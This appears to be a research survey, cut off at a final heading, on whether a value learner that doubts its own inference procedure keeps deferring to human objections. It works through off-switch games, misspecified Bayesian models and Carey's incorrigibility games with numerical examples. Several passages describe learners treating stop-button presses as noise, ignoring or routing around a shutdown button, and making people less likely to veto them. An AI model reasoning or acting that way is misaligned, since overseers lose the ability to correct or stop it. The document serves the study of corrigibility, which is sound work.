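# Second-order uncertainty about a value learner's own inference procedure

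## How a value learner defers, and what it means to doubt its own procedure

A value learner is an AI system that infers what people want from what they say and do, and acts on what it infers. AI safety researchers like the idea because people cannot write their values down completely enough to program them in, and because a system that is unsure what people want has a reason to listen when they object. But the inference needs an assumption about how wants turn into behaviour. If that assumption is wrong, the system can become confident in the wrong values and dismiss human objections as mistakes. Some researchers therefore propose adding second-order uncertainty, which means the learner keeps some belief that its own way of inferring is mistaken and so still gives weight to objections. Whether this helps depends on why a value learner would defer to people at all.

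### Inferring values by Bayes' rule

In an early version of the idea, Dewey (2011) proposed giving an agent a pool of possible utility functions (rules that score outcomes) instead of a single one, with a probability for each that depends on the agent's interactions so far (*Learning What to Value*, quoted in LessWrong's *Value learning*). Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had already developed the method for a narrower task, inferring an expert's reward function from the expert's actions.

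A learner of this kind starts with a set of candidate values and a prior, which is a probability for each candidate before any evidence comes in. It also has a human model, which gives the probability that a person with those values would behave in a certain way. Bayes' rule combines them:

P(values | behaviour) = P(behaviour | values) × P(values) / P(behaviour)

The learner raises the probability of candidates that make the observed behaviour likely and lowers the probability of the others. The candidates, the prior and the human model make up the learner's inference procedure.

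The learner ends up with a spread of probabilities over reward functions because behaviour rarely fits only one. Ramachandran and Amir give an example in which the expert's favoured action leads by chance to any of three states, and a high reward in any one of them would explain the choice. They also prove that the learner can choose the best policy by averaging the candidate reward functions and optimising the average as though it were the truth. This looks bad for safety because, on that result alone, uncertainty about values would not change how cautiously the system behaves.

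*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) points out that results of this type hold only if the learner cannot find out more about the reward. An off switch that a human controls breaks this condition, because a press is evidence of what the human wants.

### The noisily rational human

How much news depends on the human model, and most work fills that in the same way. The noisily rational model, also called the Boltzmann model, has a person choose option A over option B with probability

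P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (v(A) − v(B))))

Here v is the value of an option to that person and β is the rationality parameter. In this form, a higher β means a more reliable person. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows without limit, the probability that she chooses the better option approaches 1. In between, she makes fewer errors as the difference in value between the options grows. With β = 1, she picks the worse of two options 27% of the time when their values differ by 1, and about once in 22,000 choices when they differ by 10.

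*Human irrationality* (2021) calls this the most popular stochastic model in reward inference, and *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still pairs it with a prior and Bayes' rule. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains language models on people's comparisons between answers, uses the same formula. Developers usually use one constant β for every annotator and comparison, as Horter, Markham and colleagues note in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026). The common version of the formula omits β, which amounts to setting it to 1, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023).

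*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) collects the theoretical reasons for the model. One is that it is the maximum entropy distribution under certain constraints, roughly meaning that it assumes as little as possible beyond what the observed behaviour implies. Another is that it can be derived by assuming that agents must spend energy to find out which choice is best. Neither reason is evidence about how people actually err, and the paper calls for richer models.

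### The off-switch game

The game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues has two players, a human and a learner whose aim is to maximise the human's utility. The learner has a plan. The human knows what the plan is worth to her, and the learner has only a probability distribution over it. The learner moves first and has three options:

- It can act at once, bypassing the human. She gets whatever the plan is worth.
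- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can propose the plan and wait. She then either lets it go ahead or presses the off switch, which again is worth 0.

Suppose the learner assigns probability 0.6 to the plan being worth +10 and 0.4 to its being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the human never errs, she allows the plan when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The extra 4 is the expected loss she prevents.

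Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Deferring to a rational human is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the learner gives some probability both to the plan being good and to its being bad. They compare this with the theorem that free information never has negative expected value. The argument holds even when the learner is highly confident in the plan, so long as some chance remains that it is bad. It does depend on her decision tracking the plan's worth. If lightning threw the switch half the time, waiting would be worth 1, which is less than acting.

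People do err, of course. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, treat the human as someone who makes the wrong choice with a certain probability. Call it e, and let it be the same for good and bad plans. She now allows a good plan with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e, so deferring is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e

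This beats the 2 from acting only when e is below 0.4. Bayes' rule gives the same threshold. If e is 0.1, a press raises the probability that the plan is bad from 40% to about 86%. At 0.4, a press raises it to 50%, so the learner has no reason to prefer stopping. At 0.45, it reaches only 45%, so the plan still looks worth carrying out after she objects.

When a plan has equal upside and downside and the learner rates it as good with probability p (above one half), deferring is better only if the human's error rate e is below 1 − p, the probability that the learner's own best guess is wrong. A learner that is 90% sure tolerates an error rate of up to 10%, and one that is 99% sure tolerates only 1%, even though the human is the same in both cases. The learner therefore defers less as it becomes more confident, unless its estimate of human reliability rises at least as fast.

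Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reach a similar balance with the noisily rational human. They write the formula with β dividing the value instead of multiplying it, so in their paper a high β means a less reliable person. For a learner whose belief about the plan's worth is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from deferring over the best alternative is

gain = σ² × E[slope] − |μ| × P(correction)

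The slope is how much more likely she becomes to allow the plan as its worth rises, which is a loose measure of her rationality. A correction is any case in which she overrides the learner's best guess. The positive term multiplies uncertainty by rationality, so it is zero if either is zero.

Their example of a learner that should not defer is an autonomous car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car's task is clear and the passenger's judgement is poor, and they say it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch. That seems right, so a system that stops deferring is not always malfunctioning. The problem arises when a system assumes that a competent adult makes mistakes as often as a toddler.

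In the extreme case, a learner with no uncertainty finds deferring optimal only if the human is perfectly rational. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, proved a version of this in which the learner estimates the human's utility from her stated preferences. They then ran 1,000 simulations, each with a random utility function and 30 noisy preferences. Learners that kept a probability distribution over the utility sometimes deferred, but a learner that kept only its best estimate never did. Worryingly, a learner that is certain of its estimate has the same incentives whether or not the estimate is correct.

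Designers cannot fix this by making the learner as unsure as possible, because an underconfident learner is easy to correct but not very useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that uncertainty beyond what the evidence warrants lowers the value the system produces, and that the loss is steeper when the system has more actions to choose from.

The basic result also has limits largely unrelated to the human's error rate. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) objects that it presupposes an agent already trying to optimise a human's utility, and building such an agent is an unsolved problem. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops the assumption that the human sees everything relevant, and finds new incentives to disable the switch even when the human is rational. In the original game, the human's decision is the only source of information about the objective. Hadfield-Menell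 and colleagues concede that a learner with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide for itself. The problem of fully updated deference generalises this worry. A learner that expects to extract everything people can tell it will have no reason to defer once it has done so.

### Two ways the procedure can be wrong

All these calculations take the inference procedure as given. The learner may be unsure what the plan is worth, but the list of possible values and the error rate are fixed inputs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left the effects of a wrong model to future work. *The Veto Variable* (2026) reports a later finding by Carey that a wrong prior over the human's rationality or values can leave an agent resistant to correction in the setting meant to make it correctable. Misspecification means that the truth lies outside everything the learner's model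 allows for, and it can enter in two places.

**The true values are missing from the candidates.** Suppose a learner considers only two possibilities, that the plan is worth +10 or that it is worth +2, and gives them equal odds. In fact, the plan does a kind of harm that neither candidate represents. The learner expects acting to be worth 6. If it puts the human's error rate at 5%, it expects deferring to be worth 5.7, because under either candidate she could only use the switch to stop a good plan by mistake. When she presses it to warn of the harm, the learner treats the press as a mistake, and its odds stay the same because a mistake is equally likely under both candidates.

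**The human model misdescribes how people err.** In the simplest case, the learner has the wrong error rate. In the earlier example, where the plan is worth +10 or −10, a learner that assumes the human errs 45% of the time acts, for an expected value of 2. If the human really errs 5% of the time, deferring would have brought 5.5. The opposite mistake loses less here. A learner that assumes 5% when the truth is 45% defers and gets 1.5, where acting would have brought 2. Assuming that humans are reliable is still not a safe default for designers, because it favours deference but can worsen the reward inference that comes first. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) finds that overestimating β (a higher β means a more reliable human) is particularly harmful when the learner is inferring rewards, because it then treats each choice as stronger evidence than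 it is.

A value learner can be wrong about the pattern of people's errors as well as their frequency. Horter and colleagues use the Linda problem, a well-known psychology test in which people read about a woman with a background in social activism and judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most choose the second answer, although it cannot be the more probable one. A noisily rational person sometimes picks the worse of two answers, but every β of zero or above gives the better answer at least an even chance. So if three people in four choose the worse answer, the learner cannot explain their choices as noise around the right values. The best fit instead gives the wrong answer a higher value, with the difference times β equal to about 1.1, and more data from the same people strengthens that mistaken conclusion.

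It is less clear how often this matters in practice. The 2022 work on rationality levels also finds that a noisily rational model can approximate many known systematic biases, provided the learner estimates β instead of assuming it. That is encouraging for biases that mostly weaken the link between values and choices, but no β in the usual range can model a bias that reverses the choice, as in the Linda problem.

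The two faults can also be mistaken for each other. Benavoli and colleagues consider a person who cares about two things she cannot trade off, and who must choose between options that are incomparable to her. She may choose differently if asked again later. A learner whose candidates all have a single scale of value will interpret this as inconsistency and lower its estimate of her reliability, when the fault is a gap in its own list of values. By the off-switch game's calculation, the lower estimate gives the learner less reason to let her stop it.

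### First-order and second-order uncertainty

A value learner has first-order uncertainty when it is unsure which of the candidate values is right but takes its inference procedure for granted. The off-switch result depends on this kind of uncertainty. A value learner has second-order uncertainty when it is unsure whether the procedure itself is right: whether the list of candidates contains the truth, whether the prior was sensible, and whether people err in the way the human model assumes.

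Ramachandran and Amir use a parameter, α, to represent confidence in the expert's ability to choose well, with higher values meaning more confidence. In a footnote, they acknowledge that the probabilities should also depend on α as an unknown, but they treat it as fixed because that is simpler. Their learner can therefore doubt any reward function it considers, but not its own estimate of the expert's competence.

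Letting the learner doubt its model of the human can lead it to defer when it would otherwise act. In the earlier example of a plan worth +10 or −10, if the learner is certain that the human chooses at random, deferring is worth 1 and the learner acts. If it instead gives even odds that she chooses at random or that she errs only 5% of the time, her average error rate is 27.5%, deferring is worth 3.25, and the learner waits for her decision.

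But this doubt is itself a probability, and evidence can change it. If the learner watches her for a while and comes to put 90% on the random model, the average error rate it assigns her rises to 45.5%, the value of deferring falls to 1.45, and the learner acts without her. This does no harm if she does choose at random. But if her choices only look random because her values were never among the candidates, the learner has repeated its original mistake, this time about her competence. The doubt also covered only one number with two possible settings, and the learner needed another prior over those settings, which might be wrong too.

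A learner's doubt about its own procedure can, for a time, restore deference that first-order uncertainty alone would not support. The question is whether that deference lasts, or whether the learner also grows confident in its procedure as evidence comes in, even when it is misreading that evidence.

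## Theory: how a wrong model of people ends in confidence and disobedience

If a learner's candidate hypotheses exclude the truth, more data will not lead it to the truth. More data usually makes the learner more confident in whichever wrong hypothesis fits best. Statisticians had worked out this part of the answer long before anyone proposed a value learner.

### Learning when the truth is not an option

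When the truth is among the candidates, a Bayesian learner's probability gathers on it as observations come in. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, asked what happens when it is not. He proved that, under certain conditions, the probability still gathers on a limited set of hypotheses. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) describes these as the hypotheses closest to the truth, with Kullback-Leibler divergence as the measure of distance. For true frequencies P and a hypothesis that predicts frequencies Q, the divergence is

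D(P, Q) = sum over all outcomes x of P(x) × ln(P(x) / Q(x))

It is zero when the hypothesis predicts every outcome at its true frequency, and it grows when the hypothesis gives low probability to outcomes that happen often. The theorem puts no limit on how far away the closest hypothesis can be.

Suppose an assistant wants to learn whether a woman prefers coffee or tea. It starts by treating the two as equally likely and assumes that she orders the wrong drink 5% of the time. In fact, she wants coffee after a bad night and tea after a good one, and six nights in ten are bad. Each coffee order multiplies the odds that she prefers coffee by 0.95 / 0.05 = 19, and each tea order divides them by 19. After six coffees and four teas, the odds are 19² = 361 to 1, so the assistant is 99.7% sure that she prefers coffee. After twenty days at the same rate, the odds are about 130,000 to 1.

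The divergence from the truth is 0.56 for "prefers coffee" and 1.14 for "prefers tea", so the log odds in favor of "prefers coffee" grow by the difference, about 0.59, with each order on average. But "prefers coffee" fits her orders very poorly. If it were true, four or more teas in ten orders would happen only about once in a thousand times. The assistant still grows more confident in it, and treats four of her ten orders as mistakes, because Bayes' rule only compares the candidates with each other and "prefers tea" fits even worse.

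If exactly half her nights were bad, the two hypotheses would be equally far from the truth. Berk gives an example in which the learner's probability never settles among the remaining hypotheses, and something similar would happen here. The odds would wander up and down in powers of 19, so in the long run the assistant would be nearly certain of one drink most of the time, and would occasionally switch to the other. A learner with a wrong model can therefore be very confident even when the evidence favours neither candidate.

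The theorem holds only under certain conditions, and *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) uses examples to show that the usual assumption about the prior is not enough when the model is wrong. Giving the learner a much larger set of candidates does not by itself prevent concentration. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* proves the same kind of concentration for models with infinitely many dimensions. A larger set can bring the closest candidate nearer to the truth, but these results do not establish how near.

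A value learner also affects what it observes, because people react to what it does. According to *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, Berk's conclusion still holds if the learner's actions settle into stable frequencies, but "closest" then means closest given those actions. This seems bad for correction, since a learner that has stopped asking people will not see the answers that would count against its model.

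### How an objection becomes noise

The earlier plan is worth either +10 or −10. If past data have left the learner 99% sure that it is good, acting is worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8. If the learner also thinks people err 5% of the time, deferring is worth 0.99 × 10 × 0.95 − 0.01 × 10 × 0.05 = 9.4, so the learner acts.

Now suppose the human manages to press stop anyway. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the plan is good is now

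0.99 × 0.05 / (0.99 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 0.95) = 0.84

The learner still values going on at about 6.8 and stopping at 0. It has taken her objection into account and concluded that she probably made a mistake.

A second press would lower the probability to about 22%, and the learner would then prefer to stop. This assumes that if both presses are mistakes, they are independent ones. If the learner thinks she is repeating a single mistake, the second press doesn't change the probability. Even independent objections become less effective as data accumulate. In the coffee example, the assistant's log odds grow by 0.59 with each order, and a contrary order subtracts 2.94, so after fifty days it would take about ten contrary orders in a row to return the assistant to even odds.

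Making the learner less sure of its human model can make things worse. Suppose it gives equal probability to her erring 5% of the time and to her choosing at random. One press now raises the probability that she chooses at random from 50% to 89%, while the probability that the plan is good only falls from 99% to 97%, because the learner attributes her objection mostly to poor judgment rather than to a bad plan. If it were certain of the 5% error rate, it would want to stop after two independent presses, but with this doubt it wants to go on until the eighth.

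The same doubt can help a learner that would otherwise be certain the human chooses at random. So whether doubt about the human model preserves deference depends on what the learner would have believed without that doubt, and on which alternatives it considers. Here, the only alternative to a reliable human was an unreliable one, so the learner could not conclude that the human was reliable and its own list of values was wrong.

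Letting the assistant in the coffee example estimate the error rate itself would not fix the problem either. If it allows rates up to one half, it will conclude that she prefers coffee and errs 40% of the time. This matches the frequency of her orders exactly, so nobody could detect the mistake from a poor fit to those totals. The conclusion also makes her look too unreliable for a confident learner to defer to.

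### Carey's shutdown games

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) places the error in the learner's reward function, rather than in its model of people as in the cases above. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game, in which a machine pursues a human's goal without knowing exactly what it is. In Carey's games, what the human wants depends on a number θ, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Only she knows its value, but the learner has the correct prior over it. The learner treats her orders as evidence about θ and assumes that she gives the best order at least 99% of the time, but it is free to disobey.

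In the first game, the learner chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth 2 − 52θ, which is 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. In 90% of cases, its reward function is correct. In the other 10%, the function has a sign error, so the learner values the risky action at 2 + 52θ, which is 2 or 54. The learner's model doesn't include the possibility of such an error.

The faulty learner prefers the risky action for either value of θ, so no order can change its choice. Learning more about θ doesn't help, because the surer it becomes that θ is 1, the better the disastrous action looks. The sign error coincides with θ = 1 in 5% of cases, and each of these loses 50, which lowers the average by 2.5. Even if everything else goes as well as possible, the game is worth 0.5 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 − 2.5 = −1.05, and the human would do better not to play.

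That total depends on the numbers Carey chose. If the other payoffs stay the same, the average is negative only when the worst outcome is below −29. The faulty learner would ignore her orders regardless of the size of the loss.

Carey then adds a stop button, which the human can use after the learner has started the risky action but before the loss. Shutting down is worth 0, but the faulty learner values continuing at 2 or 54, so it ignores the button and the average stays negative. The off-switch theorem does not apply here because it requires the learner's beliefs about the human's reward to be correct. According to Carey, a wrong prior would cause the same failures in trivially modified versions of the games.

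A learner that allowed for the sign error could have recovered. Suppose the faulty learner had given 10% to the possibility that its sign was wrong, and expected her to give the wrong order 0.5% of the time. Her order to take the safe action would have raised that 10% to about 92%, and the learner would have obeyed. Second-order uncertainty works here as its supporters hope, but only because the learner's list of alternatives included the right one. Carey objects that a learner would need to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and nobody can compute with such a model. Designers will have to use approximations, which can have their own errors. Carey also argues that a test for wrong models, proposed by Milli and colleagues in the same year, leaves a learner exposed to the errors the test misses.

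Carey would prefer shutdown to depend on fewer assumptions, such as the correctness of one small module that engineers can verify. In the next version, the learner is hard-coded to shut down when told to and otherwise behaves as before. The human can now order the safe action first and shutdown second. A working learner takes the safe action and earns 1. A faulty one disobeys the first order, reaches the point where the button works, and shuts down, earning 0. The average reward is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.

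The hard-coded rule repairs the response to the button, but the rest of the learner still has the wrong goal. If there is a route that avoids the point where the button works, the faulty learner takes it and the loss of 50 returns. Carey considers two ways of changing the rewards to prevent this:

- **A large reward for shutting down.** The learner no longer avoids the button, but it also shuts down when it is working properly, so it produces nothing.
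- **Compensation for what shutdown costs the learner.** Known as utility indifference, this pays the learner whatever it expected to earn by continuing. In the version Carey tests, it works if avoiding the button has a small cost. If avoiding it brings a small benefit, for instance because the learner can reuse the button's parts, the learner avoids it.

A reward that makes the learner exactly indifferent between shutting down and its best alternative leaves its choice undefined. If the learner broke every such tie by deferring, it would have to ask the human whenever its actions could affect the chance of shutdown, and there would be little point in giving it autonomy.

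*The Veto Variable* argues that the incentive to get around human control has much more general causes than a sign error. If an agent treats its goal as settled and sees no value in being corrected, it can reach almost any goal more easily when people are less likely to override the agent. A correct goal of promoting human welfare would rule out killing people, but it would not rule out quietly making them less likely to use their veto. The argument does not apply to agents that are uncertain of their objectives, provided that their uncertainty is well calibrated and the human is rational enough. This exception does not cover a learner that has become certain of the closest wrong hypothesis.

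### Human error without the original assumptions

The original analysis of human error used a bell curve for the learner's beliefs and the noisily rational formula for the human. Wängberg and colleagues dropped both. They allow any beliefs and any pattern of errors, and show that five numbers are enough to determine the learner's choice: the probability that the plan is good, its average value if good and if bad, and how likely the human is to decide correctly in each case. It follows from their expression for the value of deferring that acting is better than deferring when

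P(good) × average gain × P(she stops a good plan) > P(bad) × average loss × P(she stops a bad plan)

The left side is the value lost when she wrongly stops good plans, and the right side is the loss she prevents by stopping bad ones. In the example where the learner is 99% sure, these are 0.495 and 0.095. Even if she stopped every bad plan, which is what the off switch is for, the right side would only rise to 0.1. The learner would still bypass her if she were cautious enough to wrongly stop more than about 1% of good plans.

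To fit human error into game theory, Wängberg and colleagues treat the human as a rational player who sometimes has the opposite of her real utility function. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, object that this is an odd way to model a mistake. They also point out that the learner in that game never learns the human's preferences. In their version, the learner first estimates her utility from her stated preferences.

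As in the original game, a learner with no uncertainty defers only to a perfectly rational human. Uncertainty is also provably necessary for deference when the human's errors aren't random but arise because she can't tell two options apart when their values are too close. Adding a small communication cost makes deference more fragile, and a learner with no uncertainty then never defers, even to a perfectly rational human, because her decision can't be better than the learner's own and asking for it has a cost.

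Benavoli and colleagues assume that both players know the prior over the human's utility, which they concede is unlikely in real applications. This assumption matters because uncertainty is necessary for deference in their model but does not guarantee it. Carey's faulty learner, for example, was uncertain about θ and still ignored every order.

### Private information

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, by Garber, Subramani and colleagues, keeps the human rational and the learner's model correct, but gives each player information that the other lacks. The players share a payoff, asking does not reduce it, and the game lasts one round.

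In their main example, a human wants an assistant to delete some files. Her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, which only she knows. The assistant has code that is either legacy or modern, which only it knows. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these payoffs:

| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

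If the assistant always asks, the human has to decide without knowing whether the code is legacy or modern. On version 1.0 the average payoff from running it is −1, so she refuses. On version 2.0 it is +2, so she agrees, and the game as a whole is worth 1. The players do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and only asks about modern code. She then knows from a request that the code is modern, so she refuses on version 1.0 and avoids the crash. This policy is worth 1.75, the most they can achieve.

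Giving the human more information can make the assistant ask less. In a variant with three versions, letting her see the full version number instead of only its first digit raises the average payoff from 1 to 4/3, but the assistant now runs one type of code without asking. Giving the assistant less information, or letting it send more messages, can also reduce deference. Similar effects of information appear when the human draws no conclusions from being asked, so they don't just come from clever coordination.

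Deferring less is the right choice in these games, so it does not show that the assistant has a faulty model. The danger is a learner that mistakes its situation for such a game. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* proves that never deferring is optimal if the human's observations add nothing to the learner's information, or if she can communicate everything she has observed. The second case resembles the problem of fully updated deference. A learner that overestimates how much it has learned from people would therefore conclude that it doesn't need their decisions.

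### Doubting that the learner will find out what people want

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) questions the principle behind the original theorem, that free information never makes an agent worse off on average. I. J. Good's proof of this principle assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. An agent can rationally refuse free information if it gives special weight to the worst outcomes, because some evidence is misleading, or if it has some doubt about how it will update.

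This second case looks awkward for second-order uncertainty. Neth thinks an advanced AI system could reasonably doubt its own updating, because exact Bayesian updating is computationally intractable and physical systems can malfunction. But a learner with such doubts may have less reason to find out what people want. The problem is smaller if the human's decision takes effect automatically, because a button press then works even if the learner misinterprets it.

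In the other argument, Neth grants all of Good's assumptions. Rob, an AI assistant, is thinking of booking a hotel for Alice. He thinks its value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90, so he is 90% sure that she wants it. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average. If her answer always reflects what she wants, asking first is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, since the hotel is worth 45 on average when she wants it.

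Now suppose that with probability ε her answer is misleading. Rob may have misheard, or Alice may be lying or deceiving herself. Asking and then doing what she says is worth

0.9 × 45 × (1 − ε) − 0.1 × 5 × ε = 40.5 − 41ε

This falls below 40 once ε exceeds about 1.2%, and Rob then books without asking. The tolerance is so small because a hotel she wants is worth 45 on average, while one she doesn't want leaves her only 5 worse off.

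Neth notes that at ε = 2%, Rob doesn't mind hearing Alice's answer but will book the hotel whatever she says. If she says no, he becomes about 84% sure that she doesn't want it, but booking is still worth about 2.8 to him on average because of the remaining chance that she does. A learner can therefore override an objection without dismissing it as noise.

Neth thinks it looks acceptable for Rob to ignore a signal that might be wrong, if Rob's prior is reasonable. But the off-switch approach was supposed to spare designers from specifying human values correctly, and a prior over those values is presumably just as hard to get right. Programming Rob to assume that people never send misleading signals would give him a poor model of human psychology, and he would do badly at many real tasks.

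## Theory: ways to make a learner doubt its own model

The learners described so far went wrong because their models left out a possibility, such as a second reason for ordering tea, a sign error, or a harm that no candidate value represented. Designers can add the missing possibilities to the prior, reserve some probability for possibilities nobody has thought of, test whether the model predicts people well, or make the learner plan for the worst case its plausible models allow.

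The plan worth +10 or −10 is a useful test of these designs. The learner that gave the plan a 99% chance of being good carried on after a press, because the remaining 1% was below the 5% error rate it assumed for people. To make the learner stop after a press, a design has to raise that 1% or change the rule that compares it with the error rate.

### A wider prior

Take the earlier learner that considered only +10 and +2 and so treated every press as a mistake. Suppose its designers add a third candidate, under which the plan does harm worth −10, and give it a prior of 5%. Acting is now worth 0.95 × 6 − 0.05 × 10 = 5.2. If people err 5% of the time, deferring is worth 0.95 × 5.7 − 0.05 × 0.5 = 5.39, so the learner waits for the human's decision. If she presses stop, the probability of harm becomes

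0.05 × 0.95 / (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.05) = 0.5

Continuing is then worth 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 10 = −2, and the learner stops. Any prior above about 3% on the harm would have made it stop.

A wider prior can also include more than one human model, but doubt about the human can again undo the benefit. If the learner initially assigns a 10% chance that the human chooses at random, a press raises that chance to 37% and the probability of harm only to 33%. Continuing is still worth about 0.7, so the learner overrides her. Whether the learner treats a single objection mainly as evidence against the plan or against the person therefore depends on the priors its designers chose.

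Some evidence supports making the list of values long. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) simulated a robot that receives orders from a noisily rational human and estimates how much she cares about various features of its actions. A robot that considered irrelevant features as well as the ten she cared about obeyed more often than one with the correct list, and still learned to do better than a robot that follows every order. A robot whose list lacked some of the ten obeyed less than it should have, and in some cases would have done better to follow every order.

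This is a good reason to include too many features rather than too few, but it is less reassuring about features nobody has thought of. The robot with surplus features could learn to give them no weight, so its candidates still included the true one.

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a person who pushes a robot arm down because she wants it to carry cups close to the table. The robot's list of possible objectives doesn't include distance from the table. Even if the robot keeps a full probability distribution over the objectives on its list, it assigns no probability to all of them being wrong. Bobu and colleagues point out that a more complex list may still omit what she wants. Rebuilding the list whenever new data arrive can also overfit it to the latest observations.

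A learner with a wider prior thus still treats the enlarged list of explanations, and the prior probabilities on it, as fixed. In response to an objection, it can only shift probability among explanations that the designers have already written down.

### A catch-all hypothesis

A list of hypotheses can end with "none of the above", which philosophers of science call the catch-all hypothesis. Salmon (1990), in *The Appraisal of Theories*, takes the name from a 1970 essay by Abner Shimony and uses early astronomy to show why the extra entry matters. Galileo saw that Venus has a full set of phases, which Copernicus's theory required and Ptolemy's ruled out. Someone who considered only those two theories would have concluded that Copernicus was right. But Tycho Brahe's system, in which the sun circles the earth and the other planets circle the sun, predicted the same phases.

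Shimony wanted scientific reasoning to stay open to new theories, so in *Vindication* he defended the tempering condition, a rule that gives any seriously proposed hypothesis a prior high enough to have a chance of acceptance. The catch-all hypothesis keeps room for hypotheses that nobody has proposed yet. According to Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, Shimony suggested giving it no numerical prior. But a value learner has to choose between acting and deferring, so its designers may want a number anyway.

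Call this number d. Suppose that under the catch-all, the plan is equally likely to be good or bad, with the same stakes as before, and people still err 5% of the time. The learner's overall probability that the plan is bad is then

P(bad) = (1 − d) × 0.01 + d × 0.5 = 0.01 + 0.49d

For the learner to defer, this has to exceed the 5% error rate, so d has to exceed 0.04 / 0.49, or about 8.2%.

With d = 5%, the plan has a 3.45% chance of being bad. After a press, the probability that it is good is

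0.9655 × 0.05 / (0.9655 × 0.05 + 0.0345 × 0.95) = 0.60

Continuing is worth about 1.9, so the learner overrides the stop button. With d = 10%, the plan has a 5.9% chance of being bad, and the same calculation gives

0.941 × 0.05 / (0.941 × 0.05 + 0.059 × 0.95) = 0.46

Continuing is now worth about −0.9, so the learner obeys. The press also makes it doubt its model. The learner had assigned a press a probability of about 6% if one of its explicit hypotheses was true and 50% under the catch-all, so the probability of the catch-all rises from 10% to 48%. Supporters of second-order uncertainty want an objection to have this effect.

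The catch-all also raises how confident the learner must be in its explicit hypotheses before it stops deferring on this kind of plan. Without a catch-all, the threshold is 95%. With d = 5%, it is about 97.4%. If d stays above 10%, the learner never stops deferring, because the catch-all alone gives the plan more than a 5% chance of being bad. However, evidence can lower d as well.

The drawback of a large d is that the learner has to ask about every plan of this kind, no matter how strong the evidence for it. Shimony similarly warns that if researchers let the suspicion of unspecified biases undermine every test of a hypothesis, skepticism will block inquiry altogether.

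### What "something else" predicts

The 8.2% threshold depends on the example's assumptions that, under the catch-all, the plan is equally likely to be good or bad and people err 5% of the time. Neither assumption follows from the statement "something else is true."

*The "catch-all" factor* (Barnard, 2015) contains part of a discussion, published in 1962, in which statisticians argued about this problem. L. J. Savage proposed completing any list of hypotheses with "something else", and thought this would work well enough if "something else" was improbable. G. A. Barnard asked what probability "something else" gives to a penny landing heads. Nobody knows, and Bayes' rule can't use a hypothesis unless the hypothesis gives the data a probability, known as its likelihood.

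For the plan, different assumptions about the catch-all lead to very different thresholds:

| If the catch-all is true | d needed for the learner to obey a press |
|---|---|
| The plan is equally likely to be good or bad, and people err 5% of the time | above 8.2% |
| The plan is certainly bad, and people err 5% of the time | above 4.0% |
| The plan is equally likely to be +10 or −100, and people err 5% of the time | above 0.8% |
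| The plan is equally likely to be good or bad, and people err 45% of the time | above 44% |
| The plan is equally likely to be good or bad, and people press at random | no value below 100% is enough |

The last row is the most worrying for this design. If the catch-all covers every way the model could be wrong, it seems natural to assume that under it the learner doesn't know what a press means either. If the learner expresses this ignorance by treating presses as random, the catch-all gives it no reason to obey, however probable the catch-all is. The design works only if the learner doubts its model of values while still trusting people to know when something is wrong.

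Salmon calls the catch-all's likelihood "utterly intractable", because estimating it would mean predicting the future history of science. He therefore compares only explicit theories with each other. Dividing one theory's posterior probability by another's cancels the term that contains the catch-all's likelihood.

This may be enough for a scientist choosing between two theories, but a learner deciding whether to stop also needs the total probability that its plan is bad. After a press, the odds of "good" over "bad" among its explicit hypotheses are about 5.2 to 1, whatever d is. If the learner used only this ratio, it would carry on. The catch-all changed the decision by adding to the total probability that the plan was bad, and the ratio leaves that contribution out.

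In the 1962 discussion, Dennis Lindley said, much like Salmon, that a posterior probability holds on condition that there is nothing new, and that he would be willing to bet on it. Barnard replied that the bet makes sense only for someone who knows the condition is true. A learner makes the bet Barnard objected to when it overrides a press because the plan is 84% likely to be good, given that its list is complete.

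### Open-minded Bayesianism

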